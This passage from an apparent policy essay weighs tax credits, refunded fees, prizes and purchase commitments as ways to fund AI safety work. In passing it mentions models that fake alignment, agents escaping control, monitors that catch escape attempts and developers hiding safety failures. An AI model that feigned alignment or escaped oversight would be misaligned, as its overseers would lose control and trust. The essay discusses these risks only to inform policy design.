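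### Developers with no tax to pay

A nonrefundable credit can only reduce a tax bill, so it pays nothing to a company that owes no tax. US companies can usually save unused business credits for up to 20 years, but a $10 million credit that a developer uses five years from now is worth about $6.8 million today at 8% interest.

This is a serious problem for a credit aimed at frontier developers. Ramzanali wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI weren't profitable and didn't pay federal corporate income tax. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.9 billion, and Mint reports that OpenAI's losses have since grown.

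Anthropic may owe tax fairly soon. Its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 is misleading, because $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge caused by the company's rising value (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*). Its operating loss was only $693 million, and in the third quarter it had an adjusted operating margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Taxable income can differ a lot from these figures. But if Anthropic had $5 billion of taxable profit next year, its past losses could offset at most 80% of that. It would owe $210 million on the remaining $1 billion, more than enough to use a $35 million credit.

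Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are profitable, so a nonrefundable credit would favor them over OpenAI whether or not they were more careful. This could affect safety. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often helps, but they warn against subsidizing one that is only slightly more careful.

Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that are losing money. If the credit is refundable, the government pays the developer in cash for any part that exceeds its tax bill. A developer can sell a transferable credit to a profitable company, probably at a discount. Another option is to apply the credit to payroll taxes, which every developer with employees owes. Small startups can already use the existing research credit this way, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax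 rules for AI companies*.

### Paying the buyers of safer models

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two law professors, Eyal and Arbel, proposes both tax credits and penalties. Developers would get a credit for safety research and faster deductions for safety work than for capability work. Customers would get a credit for buying AI products that an approved body had certified as safe. Companies that broke safety standards would pay tax surcharges, and the government would spend that money on public research on AI safety.

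Arbel suggests that the buyers' credit could be 10% per token. The credit would also reach foreign developers, who would need certification to compete on price for American customers. Arbel points out that Korean and Japanese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

The buyers' credit would have cost almost $1.7 billion in the third quarter if all of Anthropic's sales that quarter had qualified. It would also encourage people to use more AI. If a 10% lower price raised use by 20%, certified models would have to cause at least a sixth less harm per token to keep total harm from rising. A surcharge on uncertified models would give buyers the same reason to switch without making AI cheaper.

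Certification also has to be reliable. In 2010, investigators from the U.S. Government Accountability Office obtained the government's Energy Star efficiency label for 15 fake products, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. Anyone can at least check a refrigerator's electricity use with a meter. Arbel's list of properties to certify includes resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, but nobody has a reliable test for this resistance.

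Eyal and Arbel propose taking back tax benefits from companies whose AI later causes a serious safety failure, according to Narotzki's review of their paper. This is a useful check on developers that claim credits for worthless research. But a developer that had received $35 million would have to repay it if such a failure were discovered, which would give it another reason to hide the failure.

### What counts as safety

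The 25% credit would cover eight areas, including data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration. Much of that work improves the product, so developers would do it without the credit. Even research on preventing misalignment often has commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a success.

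Arbel accepts that safety is hard to separate from capability, but argues that companies would have little reason to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, because they already have every incentive to fund it. But a developer could collect a subsidy without diverting any money, by relabeling work it already does as safety research. If it moved a $400 million program for making its model follow instructions into its safety budget, a 25% tax credit would pay it $100 million for no new research.

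Evidence from ordinary research credits suggests that relabeling is common. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues studied a Chinese tax cut for companies whose research spending passed a threshold. They estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that about a quarter of the reported research was relabeled spending. If the same were true of the developer that reported $140 million of safety work, only $105 million would be real, and $35 million of the $40 million increase would be relabeled spending. The comparison is close because the 25% credit also has a threshold.

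Britain's tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 17% of the cost of its research tax relief in 2020–21. Still, Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed the evidence on research credits in *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (2000) and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to about a dollar of additional research. But Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of the US government's research spending goes into higher pay for existing scientists. The same could happen with subsidies for AI safety, at least until higher salaries attract more people to the field.

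Auditors can check salaries and computing bills, but they can't easily tell whether the research is any good. Eyal and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending and refine them as the field matures. Their model is the US tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, which Congress created in 1983. Hundreds of such drugs have since won approval, but the credit isn't solely responsible, because the same law gave their makers seven years of market exclusivity. Drug regulators also decide whether each drug works, while AI safety research has no equivalent test.

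The publication rule in the 25% credit lets outside researchers judge the work and use it, but it also makes the credit less attractive. A developer won't publish a finding for a $10 million credit if keeping it secret is worth $20 million. Arbel suggests letting developers patent safety methods, as long as they license them to everyone at modest rates. That would reward the inventor, but many methods may be too abstract to patent, and even a modest royalty would slow their spread.

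A narrower credit would be harder to abuse. It could cover only work that outsiders can confirm and that does little to improve the product, such as giving independent researchers free computing time to look for dangerous behavior.

### Grants, prizes and purchase commitments

Direct grants to universities and nonprofits avoid several of these problems. Their value doesn't depend on how much tax the recipient owes, and they don't make training a frontier model more profitable. But the government has to choose the projects, and outside researchers often lack access to the most advanced models.

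Prizes pay only for success, so they suit problems where judges can recognize a solution. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, the U.S. defense research agency DARPA paid teams whose AI systems found and fixed software flaws. The organizers had planted many of the flaws, so they could check the results. They couldn't have used this method to judge a prize for proving that a model has no hidden aims.

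Arbel also proposes rewarding safety with prestige, through a presidential medal and public safety rankings. Arbel cites a federal program that recognizes workplaces with good safety practices. Participating workplaces have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This is weak evidence that recognition improves safety, because workplaces generally need below-average injury rates to join.

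In an advance purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets a set standard. In 2009, donors began a $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that more than 150 million children received the vaccines. But those vaccines were already close to completion, so the program is better evidence about building factories than about starting research. For AI, the government could promise to buy a monitoring tool that catches 99% of the escape attempts in a secret test. Promising to buy a safe frontier model would be riskier, because it would raise the prize for winning the AI race.

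Congress doesn't appear to have enacted a tax credit for AI safety by late 2026. Its July 2025 tax law let companies deduct all domestic research costs immediately, at an estimated cost of more than $141 billion over ten years (APS News, *Science Policy News from AIP*, 2025). The deduction applies equally to safety and capability research, so most of the benefit to AI companies goes to capability. A House bill from February 2026 would create a 30% AI credit for training workers, not for safety work (FedScoop, *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*). A bipartisan draft from June would authorize $100 million a year for the federal center that evaluates AI models (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

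Britain has relied on direct spending. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The package also includes a £15 million prize, but according to UA.News it is for using AI to solve public policy problems (*UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*). Nvidia has separately promised British safety researchers $250 million of computing over five years (The News International, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*).

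### Refunding a fee

The refunded fee in the earlier table would cost the government little and would work even for developers with no taxable profit. Sweden has used a similar charge since 1992. Large combustion plants pay for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emit, and the government returns the money in proportion to the energy they produce. Plants that are cleaner than average receive more than they pay, and emissions per unit of energy fell by more than a third within a decade. Refunds of an AI fee should depend on verified safeguards rather than on output, as in Sweden, because output-based refunds would reward developers for training or selling more.

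Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit that the government would return with interest if a model caused no safety problems within a set period. This would give developers almost no incentive to reduce the worst risks, because a developer with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would expect to lose only $1,000 of a $100 million deposit. If the developer also lost the deposit when its agents escaped, and the tests cut the chance of an escape from 10% to 5%, the expected saving would be $5 million, which is still only half of what the tests cost. The $50 million refund for verified tests would be enough to make them worthwhile, provided that an auditor could confirm they were good.

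In the United States, a refunded fee would raise almost nothing if every developer did the tests, which would leave it open to challenge under the Byrd rule. A tax credit would be safer because it clearly affects the budget.
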